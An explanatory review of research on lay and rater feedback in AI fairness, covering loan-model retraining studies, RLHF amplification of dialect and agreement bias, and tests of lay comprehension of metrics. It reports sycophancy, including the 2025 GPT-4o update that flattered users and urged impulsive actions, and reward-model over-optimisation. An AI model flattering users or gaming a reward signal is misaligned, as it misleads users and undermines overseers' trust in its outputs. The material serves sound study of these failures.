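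The researchers also looked for cultural differences using Geert Hofstede's scale, which scores countries on six dimensions, including "uncertainty avoidance" (discomfort with ambiguity) and "indulgence" (acceptance of enjoying oneself). They assigned each participant their country's scores and split participants into a high and a low group on each dimension. People from countries high in uncertainty avoidance marked an average of 7.4 decisions as unfair, compared with 4.5 for people from countries low in it.

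Feedback from every group raised the ratio. It rose highest, to 0.888, with feedback from the high uncertainty avoidance group and from the low indulgence group. It stayed just below 0.8 for three groups: low "masculinity" (less competitive countries) and high long-term orientation, both at 0.792, and high power distance (more acceptance of inequality), at 0.799.

These results are weak evidence about culture. Nakao and colleagues acknowledge that Hofstede's critics object to his survey methods and to treating a country as one culture. Hofstede said that the scores do not describe individuals, yet the study had to sort individuals by them. Most of the participants (345 of 388) were in Europe. The two best groups may also contain many of the same people, since a country such as Portugal belongs to both. A gap of 0.008 from a conventional threshold means very little when it comes from a single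 calculation.

### The same verdicts under three methods

The first study by Taka and colleagues had 58 participants and covered three protected attributes. The researchers retrained the model in three ways. The first used only the decisions that people had marked unfair, with the labels flipped. The second added the decisions marked fair, with their labels unchanged. The third used both sets of decisions and the weights people suggested, but left out any case without a weight change. The table compares the original model with the pooled model, which was retrained on everyone's feedback together, using results from the 2023 version of the paper.

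| Feedback used | Ratio for gender | Ratio for marital status | Ratio for age | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair marks | +1.6% | +5.5% | +0.2% | −2.1% |
| Fair and unfair marks | +0.1% | −3.6% | +0.2% | −0.7% |
| Fair and unfair marks, with weights | +0.1% | −3.9% | −5.8% | −1.1% |

With unfair marks alone, all three ratios and the average odds difference for each attribute improved slightly. The ratio for gender rose from 0.76 to about 0.77 and the ratio for marital status from 0.65 to about 0.69, while the ratio for age still rounded to 0.46. For marital status, the average odds difference shrank from 0.27 to about 0.23. None of the three ratios reached 0.8.

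The 2024 revision reports a different result for the method with weights. It lists the method among those that improved the ratio, which rose by about 1% for age instead of falling by 5.8% as in the first version. The 58 people and their feedback had not changed, so the difference must come from how the team retrained or measured the models. The two versions could lead readers to opposite conclusions about whether users' weights helped or hurt some age groups.

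The team also built personalised models, each retrained on one person's feedback. Here, most people improved the ratio for gender and about a quarter worsened it. For marital status and age, most people made matters worse, even though the pooled model retrained on the same unfair marks had improved on both. (Pooling is the subject of a later section.)

Gender was also the protected attribute that participants most wanted the model to ignore. On average, the 23 people who adjusted its weight proposed cutting it by 357%, while the 17 who adjusted marital status proposed a 189% increase and the 17 who adjusted age proposed a 99% increase. The models behind the personalised results used only the marks, so these weights can't have caused the pattern, but they may reflect the same preference. Many lay people appear to think a lender should not consider gender but can consider a borrower's age and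 household.

### Users who could see the metrics

Nobody told participants in the first study what effect their feedback had. In the second study, 66 people gave feedback on one application at a time, and the system retrained a personalised model after each step. The only feedback they could give was that a decision was unfair. They could watch the disparate impact ratio and the average odds difference change, and could undo their latest step if they disliked the result.

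This time the original model was fairer, partly because the team used a different training set, so the two studies aren't directly comparable. The table gives the metrics for the pooled models. The counterfactual fairness score is the share of applicants whose decision stays the same when only the protected attribute changes, so 1 is ideal.

| Metric | Original model | Unfair marks | Unfair marks and weights |
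|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio, gender | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Ratio, marital status | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Ratio, age | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Average odds difference, age | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Counterfactual fairness, age | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy | 69.9% | 69.2% | 68.0% |

This is the clearest damage in any of these experiments. With weights included, the ratio for age fell by almost a quarter, and the ratio for gender fell from 0.85 to 0.78, below the conventional threshold of 0.8. The 0.78 figure comes from the paper's table. The paper's text describes the changes for gender as so slight that the ratio remains above 0.8, which is true only of the model retrained on unfair marks alone.

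Participants did not see this happen, because the screen showed each person only the effect of their own feedback on their own model, and the researchers built the pooled models afterwards. In the personalised models, the ratio for age fell by only 6% to 7% on average. But the average odds difference for age improved by a similar percentage, so whether a typical user made their model fairer across age groups depends on the metric.

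Before starting, participants chose the statement that best matched their idea of fairness. Thirty-one chose "People should be treated the same whether they are protected by law or not", which Taka and colleagues interpret as counterfactual fairness. Another 25 chose a statement that groups protected by law should not suffer disproportionate disadvantage, and 9 chose one that similar people should be treated similarly.

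The pooled model with the worst ratio for age was about as fair as the original by the standard of the 31, because its counterfactual fairness scores barely changed for gender and age and rose slightly for marital status. It was much worse by the standard of the 25. The closest metric for the 9 is consistency, which fell from 0.67 to 0.66. These metrics only loosely match what participants said, since "treated the same" could also mean that the law should not single out groups for protection. Still, the largest group of participants never saw a metric for the kind of fairness they had chosen, because the team had picked the metrics on the screen before asking them.

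### Prejudice, affordability or the method

Users' feedback could have lowered these ratios because users disliked certain groups, cared about something other than group parity, or held reasonable opinions that the retraining turned into bad decisions.

None of the loan experiments tested directly for prejudice by changing only the applicant's group, but the indirect evidence doesn't suggest that prejudice was the main cause. In the study by Nakao and colleagues, nationality weights did not separate good feedback from bad. In the second study by Taka and colleagues, the 44 people who adjusted the weight of age lowered it by 1.5% on average, yet the ratio for age still fell sharply. Their first study is more ambiguous because some participants wanted age and marital status to count for more, which might reflect prejudice against the young or the unmarried, or a belief about who repays.

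There is better evidence that users care about affordability. In the second study, the 27 people who adjusted property ownership raised its weight by 120% on average, and the 39 who adjusted income raised it by 7%. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) gave lay people more room to explain themselves by asking 18 people without training or professional experience in AI to write their own fairness criteria for a credit model. A researcher was available to turn their ideas into formulas. Of the 15 criteria that applied an existing metric, 13 concerned attributes that the law does not protect. For example, one participant wanted unskilled workers with good credit to have the same chance of approval as everyone else with good credit.

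Another participant in that study wanted decisions to depend on savings and salary instead of gender, and accepted that "some age groups indeed have a higher risk". This participant reported having been rejected in the past for being an immigrant. Despite this grievance, the participant chose a financial test that could leave a large gap between age groups.

Financial attributes widen a gap when the groups differ on them. Suppose a model approves 80% of homeowners and 50% of renters, whatever their age, and that 70% of older applicants own a home but only 20% of younger ones do. It then approves 71% of older applicants (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50%) and 56% of younger ones, a ratio of 0.79. If users make ownership count for more, so that the model approves 90% of owners and 40% of renters, the rates become 75% and 50% and the ratio drops to 0.67. In general, the gap between the age groups equals

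(approval rate of owners − approval rate of renters) × (ownership rate of the old − ownership rate of the young).

In the example, this product rises from 0.15 to 0.25. The model never uses age, so it still passes the simple test for counterfactual fairness. Similarly, in the second study, the ratio for age fell while the counterfactual score stayed steady.

Real credit data contain such links. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models (2022)* examined 1,000 German consumer loans and found that the women tended to be younger than the men, owned homes less often and had been employed for less time. In the same dataset, *Evaluating AI fairness in credit scoring with the BRIO tool (2024)* found that older borrowers repaid better. A user who rewarded home ownership and long employment when judging these loans would tend to disadvantage women and young people without intending to. The loans in Taka's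 experiments came from a different dataset, so these findings support the explanation but don't prove it.

A result from Nakao and colleagues also counts against a simple link between affordability and unfairness. In the high uncertainty avoidance group, 34% of people mentioned affordability, compared with 23% in the low group, yet the high group's feedback produced one of the two best ratios for foreigners. Perhaps the financial attributes these people cared about were not correlated with nationality in that bank's records.

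The retraining method mattered. Feedback from the same 58 people improved the ratio for marital status under one method and worsened it under two others. In the second study, adding weights to the marks lowered the ratio for age by a further 0.10, twice the fall from the marks alone, and also lowered the ratios for gender and marital status. The weights reflected users' requests poorly. When users asked for property to count for more, the method raised the chance that the trees would consider property. If the method with weights again left out cases without a weight change, that could also explain part of the difference.

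Taka and colleagues suggest that the improvements in the first study were "happy accidents" of people trying to fix other problems. If so, the damage was probably accidental too. Younger applicants lose loans whether the cause is a prejudiced user or a clumsy formula, but the remedies differ. Screening out prejudiced users would not fix a slider whose effect in the software differs from what the screen shows.

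### What twenty minutes can show

In all three experiments, people had 20 minutes for the main task, on an unfamiliar screen, with 26 to 49 attributes per applicant. In the study by Nakao and colleagues, participants marked an average of 28 of 300 decisions as fair and 7 as unfair. The team had already excluded 155 other people who finished implausibly fast, barely used the system or left questionnaires incomplete. In Taka's second study, 21 of the 66 participants described the screen as complex or confusing, 17 complained of too much information and too little time, and 35 said they had relied on looking through applications and judging by intuition.

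Taka and colleagues also showed everyone the applications in the same order, so many people judged the same few applications. If one person in the first study marked a decision fair and another marked it unfair, the same applicant entered the training data twice with opposite labels. Such conflicts were harder to detect in the second study because each person's model changed as they worked. Two people could both mark the same application unfair after one had seen it approved and the other had seen it rejected.

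The researchers recommend giving people at least an hour. Later studies have done so, with sessions of about 95 minutes in the work by Luo and colleagues and about 110 minutes in *I think this is fair (2025)*, where participants chose attributes, metrics and thresholds in person with a researcher. Luo's participants produced criteria far more precise than an "unfair" button allows, including one that compared foreign workers with other workers only among people with bad credit and short loans. But Luo's team used these criteria to assess a model and did not retrain it, so it is unknown whether slower and better-informed feedback would have prevented the fall in the ratio for age.

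## How ratings carry bias into language models

In the loan experiments, researchers put people's judgments directly into the training data. Chatbot developers usually use such judgments indirectly, by training one model to predict which answers people prefer and then using its predictions to train the chatbot. A slight tendency in people's choices can become much stronger during this process.

### From a comparison to a changed chatbot

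Developers call this process reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts with a language model that can already write fluent answers. The developer has it write two answers to the same question and asks a person which is better. After collecting many such comparisons, the developer trains a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score *r*. Training adjusts the scores until they fit people's choices as well as possible under this rule:

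P(people prefer *a* to *b*) = σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*)

This is the same curve that turned loan applicants' scores into probabilities of acceptance. The predicted split is even when the scores are equal and becomes more lopsided as the gap between them widens.

Next, the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. Training for the score alone could produce strange text that the reward model overrates, so the developer also penalises the language model for moving away from its starting behaviour. The strength of this penalty is β. A larger β keeps the model closer to that behaviour and gives the scores less influence.

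Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the known solution to this problem for an ideal case, in which training reaches the exact optimum. (Their β is the inverse of the one here.) Each answer's new probability is proportional to

old probability × e^(*r* / β)

Suppose raters compare pairs of equally good answers that differ only in dialect, and they choose the standard English version 60% of the time. The score gap that reproduces this split is ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of the chatbot answering in standard English by 1.5^(1/β). If the chatbot originally used each dialect half the time and β is 1, it ends up using standard English 60% of the time, matching the raters' preference. If β is 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of 1.5^10, or about 58, and the chatbot uses standard English about 98% of the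 time.

| Raters choosing standard English | Chatbot's use of it, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 54% | 69% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |

Most of the raters in this example can be free of prejudice. If a fifth of them always choose standard English and the rest choose at random, the group still chooses standard English 60% of the time. The other dialect is at a disadvantage even though raters care much more about accuracy, because the chatbot can write any accurate answer in either dialect and the standard version will always score 0.41 higher.

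The result also depends on where the chatbot started, because training on ratings multiplies the odds that were already there. A chatbot that began at 90 to 10 in favour of standard English would stay at 90 to 10 if the raters had no preference. So if a finished chatbot nearly always writes standard English, that alone doesn't show that biased ratings were the cause.

Real training differs from this ideal because developers have a limited number of comparisons and can stop training early or choose a larger β. The 98% is the formula's result for one setting, not a forecast for any actual chatbot.

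### Dialect in reward models

Evidence on real dialects is less clear-cut than the example. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, spoken by many Black people in the United States and Canada. They took 1,843 questions from a standard benchmark, each with a better and a worse answer, and used rule-based software to rewrite them all in the dialect. They checked how often each reward model still scored the better answer higher.

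All 17 models were less accurate on the rewritten texts, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. Some of the errors would matter to a user. When a prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English, one reward model correctly scored a refusal higher. But when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it gave the higher score to an answer that supplied a PIN.

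The team also compared the scores of the same text in the two varieties. All 17 models scored the mainstream version higher when software did the rewriting. On 2,365 pairs in which people wrote both versions, mostly from Twitter, only six models scored the mainstream version higher, while nine scored the African American Language version higher and two showed no significant difference. Clumsy rewriting may explain part of the first result, since linguistics students who speak the dialect rated examples from one of the rewriting programs only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. The human-written pairs are also an imperfect test, because they are mostly social media posts and came without a question for the reward model to score them against.

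When the question was in African American Language, every model gave higher scores to replies in mainstream English. Whether that is a bias against speakers of the dialect depends on what they want from a chatbot. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers found a chatbot that used the dialect less trustworthy than one that used standard English, but they want the speakers themselves to decide which a chatbot should use.

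None of this shows that the bias comes from people's ratings. Mire and colleagues found it in the finished reward models, and they partly attribute the loss of accuracy to how little African American Language the training comparisons contain. That is a different problem from prejudice, since raters can't mark down a dialect they never see. The remedy would be more examples in the dialect rather than less biased raters.

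*The Dialect Tax* (2026) gives further reason to doubt that the bias simply reflects prejudiced raters. Most of the reward models it tested gave different average scores to standard and African American English versions of the same text, but for every model, which version scored higher depended on the type of task. Words found only in the dialect version scored higher than words found only in the standard one. The scores also depended on the underlying language model. A reward model built on a basic version of Llama 8B scored standard English higher by an average of 0.41 points, while its counterpart built on a version further trained to follow instructions scored the dialect higher by 0.19.

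Some of the lean may come from the language models themselves. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) measured the probabilities that six language models assigned to different continuations of a text. All six assigned a higher probability to a continuation in standard English, whether the preceding passage was in standard English or African American English. A multiple-choice version gave less consistent results, with one model, Gemma-3, choosing the matching dialect 63.4% of the time. The test can't separate the effects of the models' initial training text from those of any later training on ratings. To separate them, researchers would have to measure the same model before and after training on ratings.

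### Agreeing with the user

Researchers know more about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user rather than answer accurately. The suspected bias in the ratings is a preference for answers that confirm what the user already believes.

Shapira and colleagues worked out when raters' liking for agreement would change a chatbot. They considered questions in which the user has said something false, so that some possible answers go along with the mistake and others correct it. Light training will make the chatbot agree more often if the reward model gives the agreeing answers a higher average score than the correcting ones. When the reward model fits people's choices exactly, this happens if raters favour agreement on average, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the two shares of votes).

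Training can make a chatbot agree less often even when raters prefer the agreeing answer in most comparisons. Suppose they prefer it by 60 to 40 in nine comparisons out of ten, but in the tenth they prefer an excellent correction by 99 to 1. The average log-odds in favour of agreeing is 0.9 × ln(60/40) − 0.1 × ln(99/1), or about −0.09, so training would make the chatbot agree less often. Heavier training can make it agree more often even when the average favours correction, because a few flattering answers with extremely high scores can outweigh that average.

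The team then measured how often existing reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions to which the user had suggested a wrong answer, and had a language model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score. In a second experiment, a language model wrote several replies and the team kept whichever scored highest. Choosing from more replies made the final answer more sycophantic on the questions where the scores favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others.

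These experiments support the second half of the causal chain, from biased scores to a sycophantic chatbot. The first half, from biased people to biased scores, rests on a theorem that assumes ideal conditions. The experiments used public reward models and did not examine the ratings behind them. On most questions, the correction got the higher score.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) used an AI grader to judge how far each answer in three large collections of human comparisons went along with the user. Crowdworkers rated the first collection, choosing as if they had written the request themselves. Members of the public rated the second by voting on Chatbot Arena, a website that compares chatbots. Annotators in five countries rated the third for a project on the diversity of people's values.

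| Raters | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena users | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference for agreement weak and note that it is often strongest where the user was right. That describes the ratings fairly, but the amplification formula applies to weak preferences. Excluding ties, crowdworkers and Chatbot Arena users both chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time, close to the 60 to 40 split in the dialect example. The annotators in five countries did so about 52% of the time. The comparison is loose because the more agreeable answer may also have been more accurate or better written, and the team did not train a model on these ratings.

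The same data allow a rough comparison of hired raters with end-users. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answers, because that person is more likely to share the mistake. This would be similar to outcome favourability bias, since people would approve of a chatbot because it sided with them. On accurate factual claims, crowdworkers favoured the more agreeable answer by 14.5 percentage points and Chatbot Arena users by 14.2. On mistaken claims about morality or other people, crowdworkers favoured it by 3.4 points and Chatbot Arena users by 23.4. The annotators in five countries favoured the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points.

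The conjecture predicts this, but the three groups judged different answers to different questions, under different instructions. To test the conjecture, an experiment would have to ask strangers to judge the same answers as the people who asked the questions.

Replacing the raters with written principles doesn't necessarily remove the problem, because flattery can enter the training even if no human rater prefers it. In another of the Meta team's experiments, an AI model turned values such as supportiveness and social harmony into grading rules, and a second AI model used the rules to score a small chatbot's answers during training. One rule rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Across the 20 values tested, chatbots trained with rules that emphasised a value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for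 those trained with rules that emphasised its opposite. The researchers had picked these values because they expected them to cause trouble. When they chose 20 values at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

### Lists, jargon and vagueness

The closest attempt to trace a reward model's biases to its training data concerns style. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features of chatbot answers: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they produced 100 pairs of answers meant to differ only in that feature. Three people judged each pair, and the team compared the majority's choice with the scores of four reward models and the choices of three commercial chatbots acting as judges. Across the five features, the models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time.

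The researchers next examined 2,500 examples from the data used to train all four reward models. When only one of two answers used a list, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The training data therefore favored lists and, slightly, jargon, and the reward models could have learned these preferences from it.

But the reward models favored these features more than people did. On the specially written pairs, having more of a feature correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12 on average) and clearly positively with the reward model's (0.36). The reward models seem to have learned a rough association from the training data and applied it where people, looking at the feature in isolation, did not want it. Copying raters too faithfully can't explain the gap between the two correlations.

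Lists were an exception, since people liked them too and the reward models agreed with people's choices about 85% of the time. The reward models also chose the flattering version about as often as people did (about 50% of the time), but the commercial chatbots chose it in roughly 75% to 85% of cases. A company that replaced its hired raters with these chatbots would have made its feedback more favourable to flattery.

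This study comes closest so far to linking human choices with a model's bias. The link is still a correlation, because nobody removed the lean from the original ratings and retrained the reward models from scratch.

### When the ratings come from users

Most of these comparisons came from people who were paid or invited to compare answers. A company can also learn from its own customers, who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button or stop replying. This is closer to what advocates of user feedback have in mind, because the people rating the answers are also affected by the result.

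Meta has tried both kinds of feedback on chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the system, which the company trained to make people chat more often and for longer. Comparisons by trained annotators provided the main reward. The team also built models that predicted whether a user would give an answer a thumbs-up or continue the conversation.

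In a small study, predictions of users' thumbs-up closely tracked the main reward, but the team judged them unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning, for reasons that have little to do with prejudice. Users often ignored a useful clarifying question and gave the final answer a thumbs-up, so the predictions favoured long answers over questions. People also tended to press the button at the end of a conversation, when flattery and pleasantries such as "have a good night" are common. Some activities attracted far more positive reactions than others, so a model could predict approval by recognising the activity without assessing the answer. Users who were already in a good mood might also reward whatever came next.

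In each case the thumbs-up may have been sincere, but it is a mistake to read it as a judgement of the latest answer. Meta still used the predictions, but only as an additional score for ranking candidate answers that would later serve as training examples.

Using trained annotators did not prevent over-optimisation. The twelfth version beat its predecessor 70.7% of the time according to a reward model trained on users' conversations, an unusually high figure, but only 43.7% according to one trained on internal conversations. With real users, the length and intensity of engagement fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded they had pushed the chatbot too far towards the reward model's peculiarities, and afterwards aimed to keep such win rates below 65%. They also cite this failure as a reason for not training the chatbot directly on predictions of users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up.

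On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Among several changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made the sycophancy worse.

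Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the update because of the users' positive response. It later called this the wrong decision.

This example strongly supports critics of lay feedback, because the experts had noticed something that users' approval concealed. But experts also chose to add the thumbs data, set its weight and decided to release the model. Users also helped expose the problem. OpenAI says it reviewed their feedback in the two days after the release, and in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it thanked the people who had spoken up. Ratings of single pleasant answers had misled the company, but complaints from people who had seen more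 of the model's behaviour helped it correct the mistake. In the same statement, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback and said it was exploring broader, democratic ways to collect opinions about how ChatGPT should behave.

OpenAI's explanation is only the company's early assessment of its own mistake. OpenAI published no comparison of the update with and without the thumbs data, so the size of the users' contribution is unknown.

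Both cases show that user approval can be a poor guide for training, but not that it makes a model unfair between groups. A chatbot could flatter men and women, or speakers of every dialect, equally. It would give bad advice but pass a test of equal treatment. To find unfairness, Meta or OpenAI would have had to compare the quality of the answers that different groups received before and after adding the feedback, and neither account includes such a comparison.

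User approval could produce a gap between groups if, for instance, one group pressed the button more often, or if the groups liked different things and the larger one outvoted the smaller. This is a reasonable worry about thumbs data, but these two cases aren't evidence that it happens. A later section discusses how to combine the judgements of people who disagree.

### Whether it matters who the raters are

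If chatbots pick up bias from the people who rate their answers, changing the raters should change the chatbots. To test this directly, researchers would train the same model several times, each time on ratings from a different group of people, and compare the results. Two works from 2026 are relevant to the question, but neither includes that test.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) asked 550 raters, mostly in the United States and Britain, which of two actions was preferable in a series of everyday scenarios. Raters of different nationalities, ages and genders chose the action that expressed a given trait at similar rates. This is mildly reassuring for a developer whose raters are younger than its users. However, it is little evidence about differences by dialect or race, and similar averages can hide disagreement about particular scenarios.

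Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, ask how working conditions affect raters' judgments. Someone who has spent weeks labelling distressing material may come to prefer warmer, more reassuring answers. If such effects differ at random from one rater to another, they mostly cancel out. If many raters work under the same strain, the effects can all shift the ratings in the same direction, and collecting more ratings will not remove them. Suppose half of the ratings come from people under strain, who choose the more reassuring answer 70% of the time, while the other half come from people with no preference. Overall, the more reassuring answer is then chosen 60% of the time. The paper presents this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and measures no effect on any trained model. If the hypothesis is right, some of the bias in hired raters' judgments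 comes from the working conditions their employer sets, and replacing them with other people under the same conditions would not remove it.

The Meta team's comparison is still the strongest hint that the choice of raters matters. Its annotators, who came from five countries, showed almost none of the crowdworkers' preference for agreement. But the questions and instructions also differed, so the result may have had little to do with who the raters were.

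### Removing a bias after the ratings are in

A developer who can identify a bias can try to correct for it. In the dialect example, subtracting ln 1.5 from the score of every standard English answer would cancel the raters' preference exactly, whatever the value of β. Shapira and colleagues derive a similar correction for sycophancy. It lowers the score of answers that agree with a false claim by just enough to stop training from increasing agreement. They prove that no other correction with this effect changes the trained model less. They have not tested it, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. Using such a penalty requires a reliable way to detect both when an answer agrees with the user and when the user is wrong.

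Bharadwaj and colleagues tried training reward models further on added examples. They made these by taking pairs from the training data in which neither answer had a given fault and rewriting the losing answer to include it. The models' disagreement with human majorities fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, with no loss of general accuracy. Disagreement fell most for vagueness and jargon. For flattery, it rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the reward models already chose flattering answers less often than people did and the extra training widened that gap. This is a failure by the researchers' measure, which takes human choices as the standard, but an improvement to someone who thinks people are too fond of flattery.

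A third method changes the reward model's internal calculations. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) compared the numbers inside a reward model for long and short answers, and took the average difference as the model's representation of length. They then removed that component before the model computed a score. The method reduced biases concerning length, option order and expressions of uncertainty in five reward models, without significantly harming their accuracy. Before the correction, accuracy had dropped by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an admission of doubt.

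The method did not work for sycophancy, which seems too entangled with other features to be fixed by removing a single component. Fein and colleagues suspect the same is true of fairness. They also found that several newer reward models, whose developers had tried to remove a preference for long answers, penalised length so heavily that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

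The most successful correction for a particular group of users comes from Meta's character chatbots. People who wrote in Hindi often received replies in English, partly because the reward model favoured English answers to Hindi messages. This fault resembles the one that Mire and colleagues found with African American Language. To fix it, Nie and colleagues built training examples from failures in users' conversations and corrected the reward model with extra human comparisons aimed at these users' problem. On a deliberately difficult test, the share of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%.

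## The objection that lay people lack technical competence

A person who writes to a chatbot in Hindi and gets an answer in English can see that something is wrong without knowing what a reward model is. Correcting the fault took Meta's engineers. Few people would want end-users to do the engineering, but critics also use lay people's lack of technical knowledge as a reason to keep them from judging fairness at all. That argument runs as follows:

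1. Judging whether a model is fair requires an understanding of fairness metrics and statistics.
2. Lay people lack that understanding.
3. Their judgements should therefore not shape the model.

The objection also relies on the unstated assumption that the specialists who would otherwise decide have the competence the judgement requires. Researchers have tested lay people's understanding more directly than any other part of the argument, so it is the easiest place to start.

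### How well lay people understand the metrics

The most detailed recent test is the job-matching study by Verheyden and colleagues, in which 35 human resources (HR) employees and 35 job seekers used FairAware, a dashboard the team had designed with HR specialists. Two of the dashboard's four metrics compare groups. One compares a group's rate of suggestions with the average, and the other is the disparate impact ratio, which the dashboard called the "impact ratio". The other two metrics are consistency and a version of counterfactual fairness. The dashboard also combined all four into an "overall fairness score", and participants could change how much each metric counted.

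Participants clicked through a nine-minute tutorial, took a test, spent about 17 minutes on three tasks with the dashboard, and took the test again. Their median score rose from 39.6% to 43.2%. Since the tutorial came before the first test, the rise reflects only what people learned by using the dashboard. The rise was statistically significant for job seekers but not for HR employees, who did no better than job seekers on either test.

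Before participants used the dashboard, Verheyden and colleagues asked them what an impact ratio of 0.75 means. Of the 70 participants, 40 picked the right answer from a list, which was that the disadvantaged group gets suggestions at 75% of the privileged group's rate. Participants then had to explain the ratio in their own words, with the list still on the screen. Sixteen of the 40 who had picked correctly got no marks for their explanation, and Verheyden and colleagues conclude that recognising an answer is easier than producing one. But 11 of the other 30 got full marks. Full marks were only slightly more common among people who had picked correctly (45%) than among the rest (37%), so at least one of these questions is a poor measure of whether someone understands the ratio.

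The overall test scores are also hard to interpret. Questions involving the overall fairness score, a feature of this dashboard, carried 72% of the marks, and only 16% of the marks were explicitly for defining metrics. A low test score may therefore partly reflect trouble with unfamiliar software. No AI experts took the test, so there is no specialist score for comparison. Specialists can also make mistakes. In their discussion, Verheyden and colleagues write that a high impact ratio indicates unfairness, although by their own definition a higher ratio is closer to parity.

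The study is more informative about confidence. The team measured subjective understanding (what people believed they understood) and objective understanding (what they could show on the test). The table shows how each correlated with people's familiarity and mental effort. An asterisk marks a correlation that was not significant at the 5% level.

| | Subjective understanding | Objective understanding |
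|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with fairness metrics | 0.51 | 0.20* |
| Familiarity with graphs | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Familiarity with statistics | 0.30 | 0.20* |
| Mental effort during the tasks | −0.43 | −0.17* |

People felt they understood the dashboard when its contents looked familiar and the work seemed easy. The correlation between subjective and objective understanding was only 0.26. A company that kept feedback only from users who said they understood the metrics would therefore do little to screen out misunderstanding.

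Despite their low scores, 42 of the 70 participants correctly named the group that fared worst on an attribute of their choice. Fourteen gave unclear answers, such as "gender" instead of "female". Another 14 were wrong, though only four of them named the wrong group and most of the others were too vague to count. Test scores, confidence and years of HR experience did not predict who would succeed. People who spent longer on the task did better, and the successful participants tended to be younger.

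This success owes a lot to the dashboard, which listed the three groups facing the most bias and coloured the scores like traffic lights. Participants could find the worst-off group mainly by reading off the lowest number. In another task, they had to identify which other attributes might have contributed to the bias. The team had built a diagram of the links between attributes for this purpose, but only ten people used it. Of the seven participants who called the diagram the most helpful part of the dashboard, only two had used it for this task. Lay people could read a finished measurement, but the study gives little reason to think they could work out what had caused the bias.

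### Earlier tests of understanding

FairAware's results fit with older work. In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) presented metrics to Americans as hiring rules in ordinary language. The first survey, of 147 people, used demographic parity, which requires a manager to make offers to men and women in proportion to their numbers among the applicants. One question was whether this rule always allows the manager to choose only the most qualified people. It doesn't, because the proportions of men and women among the most qualified people may differ from those among all applicants. On average, participants answered 6.2 of nine questions correctly.

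A second survey assigned each of 349 people one of four rules, and their average score was 53%. People with at least a bachelor's degree scored 14 percentage points higher than people who had not finished high school. Saha and colleagues find this troubling because they expect biased systems to harm marginalised people most, and those people may be less able to argue their own case.

The hardest rule required the manager to reject equal shares of qualified men and qualified women. Scores were 11 points lower than for demographic parity, and several participants wrote that they couldn't see why anyone would reject a qualified candidate. But a manager who rejects 30% of the qualified people in each group makes offers to the other 70%, so the rule is equivalent to a more natural one, that qualified men and women should have the same chance of an offer. The wording may have caused part of the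 difficulty, although the team did not test the simpler version. The score for this rule was also based on only four questions, because the team had dropped five that did not fit the rest.

Specialists have misreported this result too. *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders* (2024) summarises the two surveys as showing that equalised odds, which requires equal true positive and equal false positive rates, is hard for non-experts. But by the standard that Saha and colleagues had set, scores were significantly lower than for demographic parity only on the rule about rejecting qualified people, not on equalised odds.

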